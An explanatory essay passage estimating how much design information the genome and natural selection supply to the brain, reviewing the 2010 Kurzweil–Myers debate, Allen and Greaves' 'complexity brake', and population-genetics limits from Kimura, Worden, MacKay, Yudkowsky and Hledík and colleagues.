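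Some of the rules look short. Maynard Smith lists several: cells divide repeatedly, each one contains the complete genome, cells signal to their neighbors, genes switch other genes on and off, and daughter cells inherit the settings of the switches. *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* simulated growth along similar lines, starting from a single cell that contained an artificial network of genes. The cell's descendants formed circuits that could restore and classify patterns. The paper acknowledges that its principles are much simpler than real biology, but they were enough to grow a working circuit, although one far less capable than a brain.

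The egg contains ribosomes (the machines that build proteins), many other proteins, and chemical marks on the DNA that affect which genes are active. Nearly all of this comes from genes too. Maynard Smith notes that the genetic code is unusual in that it codes for its own translating machinery. Mitchell and Cheney say that the previous generation's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins and DNA marks.

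The genetic code adds a little information, because the genome can't be read without it. The code assigns an amino acid or a stop signal to each of 64 three-base words, and Maynard Smith points out that the assignments are arbitrary. There are 20 amino acids, so the whole table takes at most 64 × log₂ 21, or about 281 bits. The chemical marks could hold more. The best-studied mark is the methyl group, which cells commonly attach at roughly 28 million places in the human genome. One independent bit at each place would add only 3.5 megabytes to the 63 megabytes of functional DNA.

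Zador's lecture slides *Critique of Pure Learning* cite Dolly the cloned sheep as evidence that the genome encodes almost everything an individual inherits. Scientists put the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg from another breed, and Dolly looked like the sheep that supplied the nucleus. The experiment shows that the differences between the breeds come mainly from the nucleus, but it can't show how much all sheep eggs have in common. The fact that genes specify the egg's contents is therefore better evidence.

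### What chance supplies

Chance could add far more bits than the genome holds. Mitchell and Cheney note that genetically identical animals differ even when raised in nearly identical conditions. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) says that the genome alone is not enough to predict the effects of random gene activity and noise in development. If chance settled one yes-or-no question for each of the 10¹⁴ connections in a human brain, it would add 10¹⁴ bits, or 12,500 gigabytes.

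Hardly any of these bits are part of the brain's design. Identical twins have different random wiring, and both learn. If a fraction f of the random outcomes gives a brain that can learn, choosing an outcome that works takes log₂(1/f) bits. Even if only one outcome in a thousand worked, that would be about 10 bits. An engineer could supply the randomness with a random number generator, or with a short deterministic program whose output looks random.

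Around 1960 Maynard Smith thought of using twins to measure the information in a body. He imagined making pictures of two identical twins out of black and white dots and enlarging the dots until the pictures matched. The number of dots would be the information that the twins' shared genes had to supply. He later recognized that this method was flawed, because a picture of a black circle may contain thousands of dots even though a one-line formula specifies it. Enlarging the dots removed the accidental differences between the twins, but the count still measured the size of the picture rather than the length of the instructions needed to produce it.

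*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared models of the fruit fly's visual system, based on its measured wiring and the geometry of its eye, with randomized versions. The versions that kept the same total length of wiring and the same mix of long and short connections were consistently close to the real wiring in visual accuracy, but always below it. Some versions with many more long connections did better, but they needed much more wiring. On this task, random wiring with the right general statistics could therefore replace the fly's exact wiring with only a small loss of accuracy.

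Randomness can make a short genome work better. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) changed the genomic bottleneck method so that the artificial genome sorts neurons into types and stores an average connection strength and a spread for each pair of types. Each network then draws its own connections at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this version was more accurate than the original, which fixes each connection, when compression was heavy, but less accurate when it was light.

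Lachi and colleagues also tested their method on simulated movement. With as many cell types as hidden neurons, and therefore no compression, the random networks earned about 75% of an ordinary trained network's reward on a four-legged "ant" and about 45% on HalfCheetah. Performance declined gradually with fewer types, then dropped sharply at around 16. When the team drew 100 ant networks from the same genome, the networks varied widely in how well they controlled a normal body and one with longer legs.

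### What experience supplies

Experience supplies the facts and skills an adult has learned, but it may also help build the brain that learns them. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) tested this in zebrafish larvae, which swim along with a moving visual pattern. Larvae raised in the dark developed the response normally. The team raised others in a drug that blocks nerve impulses. After the drug was washed out, these fish responded with 75–90% accuracy, so the circuit had formed without visual experience or nerve impulses.

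Other circuits depend more on sensory input. *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum* reviews experiments in which a period of darkness left zebrafish larvae worse at hunting in the long term. When researchers removed the eyes of fish, new neurons in the optic tectum, a visual center of the brain, failed to form working connections with older neurons. According to the review, nerve activity plays a critical role in the embryonic brains of mammals, while genetically programmed wiring is more common in lower vertebrates. Experiments that silence nerve activity in fish may therefore reveal little about human brains.

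A human brain may need light and sound to finish its wiring, but it doesn't need any particular scene. Children who grow up in forests, deserts and cities all learn to see, and they learn whatever language they hear. An engineer could supply ordinary video and sound, which count as data. Direct teaching provides much less information. Zador notes in his slides that a person who labeled an object every second for a year would provide only about 3 × 10⁷ examples. If each label were one of a thousand names, that would be about 300 million bits, less than the 500 million in functional DNA. Zador concludes that humans do not rely mostly on labeled examples.

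Culture is the one input an engineer could not easily replace with something generic. Zador attributes human success to cultural transmission, which he says "breaks the genomic bottleneck". People may learn ways of reasoning from one another as well as facts, in which case part of what makes human intelligence general is not in the genome. The engineer would not have to write that part, because books and recordings already contain much of it. But a short program without access to that material might be no more capable than a human who had grown up alone.

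## The 2010 dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

The genome argument reached a wide audience in August 2010, when Kurzweil presented it at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. Ganapati reported Kurzweil's arithmetic in the *Wired* article *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. Kurzweil rounded the genome's 750 megabytes up to 800 million bytes and said that compression reduces this to about 50 million. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equated it with a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, head of a computational neurobiology lab at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the human brain. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it and gave it knowledge.

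Several of these numbers are uncertain. The best compressors need more than ten times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes for the whole genome, although the estimate of 63 million bytes for functional DNA is close to his figure. His assignment of half the information to the brain is a guess. His figure for the genome had also changed. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he put it at about 23 million bytes after 30-to-1 compression. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which *Responses to contrarianism in AI* excerpts, gives a range of 30 to 100 million bytes.

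The last step assumes 25 bytes per line of code. But these bytes are compressed, so they should be compared with compressed code. If program text shrinks to a quarter of its size and a line has 40 characters, 25 million bytes hold 2.5 million lines. A 2010 post on the blog Weird Things, *whoops, ray manages to do it again…*, rejected the step to a million lines altogether. Its author later admitted overlooking that Kurzweil was counting only two bits per base.

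### The exchange

The first version of Ganapati's story mistakenly put the reverse-engineering of the brain "only a decade away", in 2020. The corrected version, *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2030* (2010), changed this to two decades. According to ewjordan (2010), in *Complexity of Intelligence*, the ten-year estimate belonged to Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project.

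Myers responded to the first version on August 17 in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, calling it "utterly false" that the design of the brain is in the genome. In his view, the genome holds molecular tools and some conditional logic that lets cells react to their surroundings, and the brain emerges as the cells interact. He argued that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain from the genome, and that biologists could not yet even predict how a protein folds. *Wired* corrected the date to 2030 within about a day, since an August 18 post in the MetaFilter forum thread *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010) already gives the new headline.

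Kurzweil replied on August 20 that his timeline had been two decades and that he had meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. He denied proposing to reconstruct the brain from the genome, and said he had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He gave repetition in the brain as another reason to expect a simple design. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

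The next day Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, wrote that he had never cared about the date. He objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much researchers knew about the brain or still had to learn. He also argued that growth adds information, so the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. On August 23 the neurologist Steven Novella wrote in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that Myers was too harsh, but mostly agreed with him about the brain.

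By then the participants had run four claims together:

- An engineer could work out how to build a brain by reading the genome.
- The genome limits the length of the brain's innate design.
- The brain's repeated modules show that its design is short.
- Researchers will understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030.

Novella pointed out that both Kurzweil and Myers rejected the claim about reading the genome, but he was wrong to add that no one was arguing that the brain's design is in the genome. Kurzweil was arguing that, and he repeated it in 2011. The genome could contain a design that nobody can see by reading it, just as a compressed file contains a picture that nobody can see by looking at the bytes.

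### Proteins and simulations

Myers used two proteins that play a role in the brain to argue that Kurzweil's numbers were absurd. RHEB is a chain of 184 amino acids and FABP7 is a chain of 132, and Myers said Kurzweil would reduce them to about 12 and 8 bytes. Myers seems to have counted one byte per amino acid and divided by 16, the ratio of 800 million to 50 million. But that ratio is an average for the whole genome, and Kurzweil attributed it to the genome's massive redundancy, which a single gene mostly lacks. His argument therefore doesn't require RHEB to fit in 12 bytes. Since there are 20 amino acids, specifying an arbitrary chain of 184 takes 184 × log₂ 20, or about 795 bits, which is 99 bytes.

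Myers's larger point was that nobody could deduce what RHEB does from its sequence. Biologists had to find out by experiment how it interacts with other proteins to regulate cell growth. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could design a brain by reading DNA, but it isn't evidence that the design is long. The interactions follow from the proteins' sequences, the state of the cell and the laws of chemistry, and working them out by experiment or computation adds nothing to the length of the sequences. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of many proteins by then, but not everything they do.

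Myers also wrote that the genome is the data and development is the program. Renaming them doesn't change the total length, since a description has to include both. His objection matters if development adds a lot of design from outside the genome. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread put this in programming terms, saying that the code might be only a million lines but the virtual machine needed to run it would be very hard to build. Nobody knows how long a computer substitute for the cell's chemistry would be, so Myers may be right that a faithful simulation of a growing brain would take far more than 25 million bytes.

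ewjordan accepted this but argued that AI researchers don't need to simulate a brain, only to match its abilities. The argument compares all the algorithms that DNA can produce with all those that a computer can run. If a fraction f of the algorithms in one of these collections is intelligent, it takes about log₂(1/f) bits to pick out one that is. Unless DNA is unusually good at producing intelligence, f should be about as large for computers, so some program of 50 million bytes or less should match the brain. DNA is clearly good at folding proteins and making copies of itself, because its survival depends on them, but ewjordan saw no reason why it should have a similar advantage for intelligence.

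This is plausible but not a proof. Cells easily grow into huge networks of signaling units, which might be the advantage that intelligence needs. But a programmer can set up a simple network in a few lines of code, so copying that advantage may not take many bits. ewjordan also joked about how much work would remain, since fifty million bytes allow 2^400,000,000 different programs, and knowing that one of them is intelligent is little help in finding it.

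### The Intel chip and the growing seed

In his second post, Myers compared the genome to an Intel processor. Nobody would conclude from its transistor count that all the operating systems and games it runs must be simple. An engineer who wrote a perfect emulator of the chip would still not have the game *Halo: Reach*.

The comparison holds for an adult mind. A chip's design doesn't limit the complexity of its software, because programmers write the software separately, and the genome likewise doesn't limit how much an adult can know. But Kurzweil never said it did. In *The Intelligent Universe*, he estimated that an adult brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes, millions of times more than the genome.

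The comparison could refute a limit on innate design only if every brain received a counterpart to the software, meaning a large body of design that came from outside the genome and that ordinary experience couldn't supply. Myers didn't identify one. He wrote that nobody can buy the human operating system on a DVD, but babies don't receive a separate operating system either. Whatever plays that role in a child comes from the genes, which Kurzweil had counted, or from experience and culture, most of which an engineer could also provide.

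Myers's general claim that growth adds information fails for a similar reason. Deterministic growth adds almost no information, and a learner doesn't need the particular bits that chance and experience add.

### Repeated modules

Kurzweil argues that repeating a module adds almost nothing to the length of a description. A count of one billion takes 30 bits to write, and a count of ten billion takes 34.

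Myers agreed that the cortex consists of broad arrays of similar elements. But he said that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that these differences matter and are not in the genome. Novella argued similarly that it isn't enough to describe one module and say how many there are, because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body. He thought Kurzweil might have a point about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view. But he considered that the easiest case, and saw no such simple layout in the regions responsible for abstract thought and planning.

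The genome cannot specify these differences one at a time. One yes-or-no choice for each of a billion modules would take 125 million bytes, about twice as much as all the functional DNA holds. The variety that Myers and Novella describe must therefore come mostly from general rules, chance or experience. A single rule can give every neuron its own set of connections, as in Zador's example of a grid.

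Kurzweil overstated how much the modules support his case. In 2011 he asked how tens of millions of bytes of design could produce 100 trillion connections, and answered that it was obviously "through redundancy". He was inferring the repetition from the size of the genome, so he could not also use it as independent evidence that the design is short. Anatomy could provide independent evidence, but only if modules that look alike also work alike.

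### Whether a brain exists before experience

Kurzweil had written that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Novella replied that this premise was invalid because no brain exists prior to that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, and binocular vision needs input from both eyes. The motor system needs movement against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language.

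Novella was right about the biology, and Kurzweil's wording was careless. The developing brain receives signals from the body long before birth, so its design is never complete before experience begins. But the limit on the design's size doesn't depend on the design being complete first, because it counts only the bits an engineer must supply in addition to an ordinary environment. Similarly, a program that needs to read a file while it runs doesn't get longer when the file does.

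Everything on Novella's list is also generic, so an engineer could provide it without designing what the learner would get from it. Novella would have a stronger case if normal development depended on a long, very specific sequence of experiences.

Kurzweil's distinction between innate design and learned content therefore holds, but it makes his main claim less impressive. A million lines of code could at most describe something like a newborn's brain, which someone would then have to teach. When Sejnowski and Kurzweil spoke of simulating "the human brain", many readers probably imagined an adult's.

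### The complexity brake

The argument resumed in October 2011, when Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict, and Kurzweil expected it around 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their case, human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people would need to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect this to happen by 2045.

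Their main reason was the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows. The extracts in *Existential risk from AI* add that major breakthroughs come irregularly and not when predicted. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts that Allen and Greaves also compared the brain to a bird, since a complete account of a bird's anatomy would not explain how it flies.

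Allen and Greaves brought the genome back into the dispute with a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. They wrote that a computer has billions of identical transistors, but that evolution and the environment have "individually refined" every structure and circuit in the brain. A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen didn't appear to have read his 2005 book. In his answer to the passage, reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he said that every circuit can't possibly be unique, because the design would then take hundreds of trillions of bytes and the genome holds only tens of millions. He added that learning does contribute a lot of information, but that AI systems can learn too.

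Kurzweil's answer works if Allen and Greaves meant that evolution had shaped each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, since the genome is too small to record the results. But tens of millions of bytes are more than enough to describe thousands of structures with separate evolutionary histories, and a brain made of them would be very hard to understand. Allen and Greaves also mentioned the environment, which can refine a circuit without information from the genome.

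The genome figures are also irrelevant to the brake, which concerns the pace of science rather than the length of the design. Kurzweil's better answer was that he proposed to study how types of neurons and functional modules work and then borrow their methods for AI, not to copy a whole brain without understanding it.

### Kurzweil's dates in 2026

Kurzweil's dates for understanding the brain don't all refer to the same achievement. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2005), he called it conservative to expect effective models of the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. In a Computerwoche article, he told an interviewer to expect a very accurate and detailed simulation of all the regions by the late 2020s. In 2010, he said we would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he gave 2029 as the date for a functioning artificial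 brain.

The models had not arrived by the mid-2020s. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no one had yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, at a resolution that shows every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends). Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and too little data to set the neurons' parameters correctly. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful model needs.

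A detailed simulation of the whole human brain looks out of reach for the late 2020s. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that emulating a human brain was probably still a few decades away. It estimated three to eight years for a zebrafish larva or a fruit fly. For the mouse, researchers had a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the animal's 70 million. An emulation has to work for the same reasons as the original, which is a stricter standard than Kurzweil's "effective models", although he had also promised accuracy and detail.

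Kurzweil's prediction for 2030 is harder to judge. Novella pointed out in 2010 that "basic functions" was vague enough for Kurzweil to claim at any time that he had been right, and that someone could argue scientists already understood those functions.

Kurzweil was right that the tools would improve quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron's connections fell from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But researchers still can't work out what a circuit does from its wiring alone, and Allen and Greaves made much the same point with their bird comparison.

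Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up better than his forecasts for neuroscience. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026, states that he still gives 2029 as his date for human-level AI. That date no longer depends on reverse-engineering the brain. Max Schons, who led the work on the emulation report, told the Allen Institute that large language models replicate some human behavior without using the brain's architecture. Allen and Greaves had written that the necessary software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They were right that this understanding would come slowly, but AI has advanced far without it.

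## How much design natural selection can add and keep

The estimates of functional DNA leave room for a design of about 500 million bits. Several researchers have looked for a tighter limit in how natural selection works. Selection can add only a limited amount of design per generation, because it acts only through differences in how many offspring individuals leave. It can also keep only a limited amount in total, because it has to remove the damage that mutations do to the design. If the limit on gains were low enough, the brain would have had too little time to become complicated. The limit on the total would apply however long evolution ran.

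Either limit would also apply to the length of a learning program. If selection has contributed K bits to a genome, then roughly one in 2^K of the genomes that chance alone could have produced would work equally well, so about K bits are enough to specify one. Any code needed to replace the cell would add to that length.

### Kimura's estimate and Worden's limit

In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how fast natural selection adds information to the genome. Suppose a helpful gene variant starts in a fraction p of the population and spreads to everyone. A randomly chosen individual had the variant with probability p before and is certain to have it afterwards, so the genome has gained log₂(1/p) bits. A variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 adds ten bits.

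While the variant spreads, individuals without it die early or leave fewer offspring. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1957 that the total loss depends mainly on how rare the variant was at the start and hardly at all on how useful it is. In the simplest case, the total loss is ln(1/p) times the size of the population, where p is the variant's starting frequency, so each bit requires a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 of a population. Kimura put the actual loss at 0.199 of a population per generation, partly on the basis of Haldane's guess that a species replaces one gene variant every 300 generations. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that this comes to about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

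Kimura's 0.29 bits was an estimate of the usual rate. Robert Worden derived a ceiling in 1995 and restated it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He measures information in the traits of a species rather than in its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later everyone has blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. If each pair has N offspring and the population stays the same size, two of them survive to breed on average, so selection can pick at most one in N/2. The long-term gain is therefore at most about

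log₂(N/2) bits per generation

for the whole species. Four offspring per pair allow one bit, and sixteen allow three. Eyes, immune system, brain and everything else have to share this amount. A species can break the limit for a short time. If moles had lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, their descendants could regain a complete eye within a few generations.

Worden illustrates how slow evolution is with a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owners 20% more offspring. Only one individual in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, would have it by chance, so it has to evolve in steps. He divides it into ten steps of four bits, each of which gives 2% more offspring. One individual in sixteen has the first step by chance. Individuals with it make up half the population after about 130 generations, and the next step can begin. The ten steps take about 1,300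 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the wait for the right mutations.

Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, which Worden takes to be about 100 million generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 100 million bits to the design of the whole animal. He supposes, for illustration, that a tenth of this went to the nervous system, and concludes that the design of any animal brain has at most about 10 million bits. That is 1.25 megabytes, or about 31,000 lines of code. It is a fiftieth of the estimate for functional DNA and falls within Carmack's estimate for AGI.

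Worden also uses the limit to argue that humans have added very little to the brain design of other primates, but he mistakenly equates two million years with 10,000 generations. At 20 to 25 years per generation, two million years contain 80,000 to 100,000 generations, so a tenth of a bit per generation would allow 8,000 to 10,000 bits instead of 1,000.

### How recombination raises the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay derived a far higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. His model, as Worden describes it, treats the genome as a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and defines fitness as the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

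Suppose the genomes, each G bits long, start out random. The number of good bits averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The top half of a bell-shaped distribution averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so removing the bottom half raises the average by about 0.4√G good bits. The survivors then mate, and each child takes some of its bits from one parent and the rest from the other (recombination). The children have the same average as their parents, but the mixing makes them vary about as widely as the previous generation did before selection. The next round of selection can therefore add about 0.4√G good bits again. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is about 4,000 good bits per generation.

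Without recombination, the best genomes produce near copies of themselves and the variation soon runs out. Only new mutations replace it, and MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation.

But a good bit is not the same as a bit of information. The programmer Wei Dai illustrated the difference in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). Alice is taking a true-or-false test and knows none of the answers. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. He tells her whether true or false is the more common answer, and she gives that answer to every question. On a test of 10,000 questions, she will get about 40 more right than by guessing.

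MacKay's population is in a similar position after one generation, when each site in the genome is only slightly more likely to be good than bad. A site that is good with probability p holds

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

of information. For p = 0.6 this is only 0.029 bits. Added up over the whole genome, the first generation's gain is about 0.46 bits, whatever the value of G. But the information grows with the square of the shift in p, as long as the shift is small. After ten generations it is about 46 bits, and after a hundred it is about 4,600, an average of 46 bits per generation. Making all G sites good takes a number of generations proportional to √G, so MacKay's rate of about √G bits per generation is correct as an average over the whole process.

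Worden claimed that his limit also holds for sexual species, though he admits that his mathematics was not rigorous. Wei Dai found the gap in the 1995 paper, where Worden offered only what he called a plausibility argument to cover the crossing-over of chromosomes, which recombines the genes on them.

### Whether the effects of genes add up

Worden replies that MacKay's model is irrelevant to real species because it adds up the effects of separate genes. A protein works only if its whole chain of amino acids folds properly. A chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, so their contributions multiply. In a brain, each type of cell has to connect to the right types of other cells, and Worden thinks a complex organ fails if one detail is wrong. He adds that bad variants should vastly outnumber good ones, so a species needs many generations just to find a good one.

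Assuming that genes multiply fitness, rather than add to it, is not enough to defend his limit. If every gene multiplies fitness by some factor close to one, the logarithm of fitness is a sum of the genes' separate effects. Ranking individuals by this logarithm gives the same order as ranking them by fitness, and selection in MacKay's model depends only on the order. The objection is much stronger for details that are all-or-nothing, or whose value depends on the other genes.

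Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe how much interactions between sites in the genome can limit selection. They use a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and evolves until no single change would improve it. If the sites don't interact, selection finds the best base at every site, which means changing about three-quarters of them. If every site affects every other, the population gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, where L is the number of sites. For a genome of five million sites, that is about 17.

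Real genomes lie between these extremes. According to Barton's *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* (2016), the usual model of traits affected by many genes still works when the genes interact, if selection on each gene is weak enough. Even in the long run, interactions may only modestly affect how far selection shifts a trait. Adding up the separate effects of genetic differences is therefore a fair approximation for traits that depend on many small ones, but a poor one for the folding of a single protein.

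Worden also argues that sex cannot speed up the spread of an existing variant. This is true of one variant, but recombination allows many to spread at the same time. In an asexual species, the carriers of different variants would mostly displace one another. By Worden's way of counting, a hundred variants on separate stretches of DNA, each as common and as useful as the first step in his sense organ example, would add 400 bits in 130 generations, or about three bits per generation. The standard deviation of fitness would be at most about 10%.

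MacKay's rate still requires a population that already has plenty of useful variation. Yudkowsky noted that nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and Wei Dai suggested that helpful mutations may be too rare for such gains. The rate of √G shows that one bit per generation is not an upper limit, but √G is a poor estimate of how fast brains evolved.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

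Yudkowsky's figure of 25 megabytes is a limit on the amount of design that selection can keep. His 2007 post started from a rule biologists call "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every embryo that carries it disappears at once, after one death. A mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. In the long run, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise, so maintaining a slightly useful DNA base takes as many deaths as maintaining a vital one.

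He then applied the rule to mammals, assuming that they can sustain about one bit of selection per generation, which means losing half of their offspring to it. Copying errors occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per base per generation, so a genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases gains about one harmful mutation each time it is copied, which is the most that this amount of selection can remove. At two bits per base, 10⁸ bases hold 25 megabytes. In the comments, Yudkowsky granted that a brain becomes more complex once its neurons are exposed to the environment, but he wrote that the "core learning algorithms must still in principle be specifiable in 25 megabytes".

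To check the calculation, Yudkowsky wrote a small simulation. Each pair had four children, and the fitter half of all the children survived. With a 10% chance of mutation per bit, he expected selection to maintain 10 good bits, but it maintained 20. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster, used 1,000 individuals with 1,000 bits each, and varied the mutation rate μ from 3% to 14%. The number of good bits was proportional to 1/μ², whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied 1/μ. At a mutation rate of 0.5%, about 947 of the 1,000 bits stayed good.

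Commenters on the post then ran the program without sexual reproduction, and the number of good bits was again proportional to 1/μ, so the argument was roughly right for asexual species. One of them got 6 good bits at a mutation rate of 10%, 12 or 13 at 5%, and 27 at 2.5%.

A summary on the forum LessWrong explains what went wrong. A death removes all the harmful mutations its victim carries, and the individuals who die tend to carry more of them than the survivors. Suppose the average individual has M harmful mutations. With random mating, individuals typically differ from this average by about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √M. In a genome of G sites, about Gμ new mutations arise per individual in each generation, and selection can keep up as long as Gμ is no larger than about √M. Since M can't be larger than G, the longest genome that selection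 can maintain has

Gμ ≈ √G, or G ≈ 1/μ²

sites. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, that is 10¹⁶ sites, about three million times as many as the human genome has. This assumes that selection always removes exactly the least fit half, which real selection doesn't do, but the margin is enormous.

Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation. He added a warning to the post and advised readers to cite the Human Genome Project's count of fewer than 25,000 genes and the biologist George Williams, who argued in 1966 that most species reached their limit of complexity long ago. He still thought a gain of about one bit per generation fitted the time evolution has taken, and he saw no reason to think a dog is more complex than a dinosaur.

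LessWrong points out that the failure of the calculation doesn't show that the genome holds more than 25 megabytes. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had noticed that the calculation made a testable prediction that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA, or about 100 million bases. The estimate for humans is 253 million functional bases, two and a half times that limit. The gene count is weak evidence for a low limit, because most functional DNA lies outside the protein-coding genes.

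### Measuring selection against neutral evolution

Part of the disagreement between Worden and MacKay came from their different definitions of information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, offer one that covers both. They compare evolution under selection with neutral evolution, in which the same population mutates and reproduces but no variant has an advantage. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) under selection and φ(u) under neutral evolution, the information is

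D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)]

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. If selection fixes n bases exactly and leaves the others to chance, D is 2n bits. If it only makes the better base slightly more likely at each of many sites, every site contributes a small fraction of a bit.

The outcome can be a trait, one individual's genome or the make-up of the whole population. Hledík and colleagues prove that a trait holds at most as much information as the genome, which holds at most as much as the population. So a limit on the population's information also applies to the design of the brain.

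The cost of selection in their theory is a measure of how much fitness varies:

C = Σ x ŵ log₂ ŵ

Here x is the share of the population with a given genome, ŵ is that genome's fitness divided by the average, and the sum runs over all genomes. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average number, C is 1. If selection alone decides which two of a pair's sixteen offspring survive, C is 3, which is exactly Worden's limit. But Hledík and colleagues prove a much higher one. The information gained in a generation is at most

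k × N × C

where N now stands for the number of individuals in the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. Each new individual has k parents, and C measures how far selection biases the choice of each parent. Selection therefore influences kN choices in every generation, while the older limits allowed only as much information as a single choice provides.

The older limits are correct when selection is as strong as possible. Without selection, a new variant carried by one individual out of N would eventually take over with probability 1/N. To guarantee that it does, selection must let only its carrier breed in the first generation. The cost of selection is then log₂ N, and it adds log₂ N bits, or one bit per unit of cost. Weaker selection raises the variant's chances only slightly, but Hledík and colleagues show that it can add up to N bits per unit of cost. Most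 of the effect of strong selection is to make the variant spread faster, which doesn't increase the final amount of information. Kimura's and Worden's limits are low because their calculations left out chance in finite populations.

A species can gain information faster from weak selection on many variants than from stronger selection on fewer. Suppose 10,000 variants worth 0.2% each replaced the hundred worth 2% each. Fitness would vary just as much. Each variant would take ten times as long to spread, but a hundred times as many would be spreading, so the species would gain information ten times as fast.

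Hledík and colleagues calculate how fast humans could, in principle, have gained information. With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of only 0.03, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be 600 million bits, a tenth of what the genome can hold. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

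### How much selection can keep

Hledík and colleagues calculate how much information selection can maintain at sites where one of two variants is better, but they have not found a general limit. If selection removes every harmful mutation as soon as it arises, each site holds one full bit. In a population of size N with mutation rate μ per site, Nμ mutations arise at each site per generation, and removing each one adds 1/(N ln 2) to the cost of selection. The total is μ/ln 2 per bit, so one unit of cost maintains ln 2/μ bits.

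When the better variant's advantage s is so small that chance affects its frequency more than selection does, the site holds only about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, but the cost of keeping them is also only about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). The ratio is N/μ bits per unit of cost, or more exactly N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)).

| Selection at each site | Bits kept per unit of cost | With μ = 10⁻⁸ and N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | ln 2/μ | 69 million bits (8.7 megabytes) |
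| Very weak | N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) | 10¹² bits (125,000 megabytes) |

Yudkowsky's figure of 10⁸ bases is close to the one for very strong selection. Under weak selection, a cost of 0.03 would allow 30 billion bits, five times as many as the human genome can hold, so the genome's length would be a tighter limit than selection.

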